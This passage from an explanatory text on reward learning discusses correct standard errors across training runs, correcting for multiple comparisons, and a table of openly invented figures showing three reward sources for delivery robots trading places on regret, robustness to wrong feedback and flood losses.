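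|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.52 |

Treating the 500 episodes in the first row as independent would give a standard error of 0.27, far below the correct 2.0. The orchard study's significance tests compare episodes, and its main text does not give the number of training runs. For a learned reward, each repetition should begin with new feedback data, because the reward can vary as much as the policy does. Giving every method the same sequence of disturbances, as Cho and colleagues did, makes the comparison more precise.

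Making more comparisons also raises the chance of a false "significant" result. Comparing three methods in pairs on four measures takes 12 tests. If the methods were all equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false result at the 5% level would be 46%. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues (2026) account for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones.

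### Three methods that change places

Even a well-designed comparison may have no overall winner. The invented figures below describe delivery robots trained on rewards from three sources. The best possible intended return is 10 a day. The first three columns give regret per day, and the last gives the return a robot loses in a flood, relative to its own undisturbed performance. Lower is better in every column.

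| Source of the reward (invented figures) | Original policy | New policy trained on the finished reward | Policy after 30% wrong feedback | Total lost in one flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | **0.4** | 3.0 | 1.8 | 24 |
| Comparisons | 0.9 | **1.0** | 3.5 | **12** |
| Repaired hand-written reward | 1.5 | 1.8 | **1.6** | 18 |

A developer who will keep the original policy and trusts the feedback would choose demonstrations, while one who plans to train new robots on the same reward would choose comparisons.

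The choice is less clear if the feedback is unreliable. Wrong answers raise the regret of the repaired reward by only 0.1, compared with 1.4 for demonstrations, so the repaired reward is much more robust. But its regret under noise is only 0.2 lower, and each method has a standard error of 0.5, so these results don't show which one does better under noise.

The last column should also be compared with normal performance. Over 30 days with one flood, the robot trained from demonstrations earns 30 × 9.6 − 24 = 264, and the one trained from comparisons earns 30 × 9.1 − 12 = 261. The first robot earns slightly more even though it loses twice as much in the flood. With two floods, it earns less, 240 against 249.
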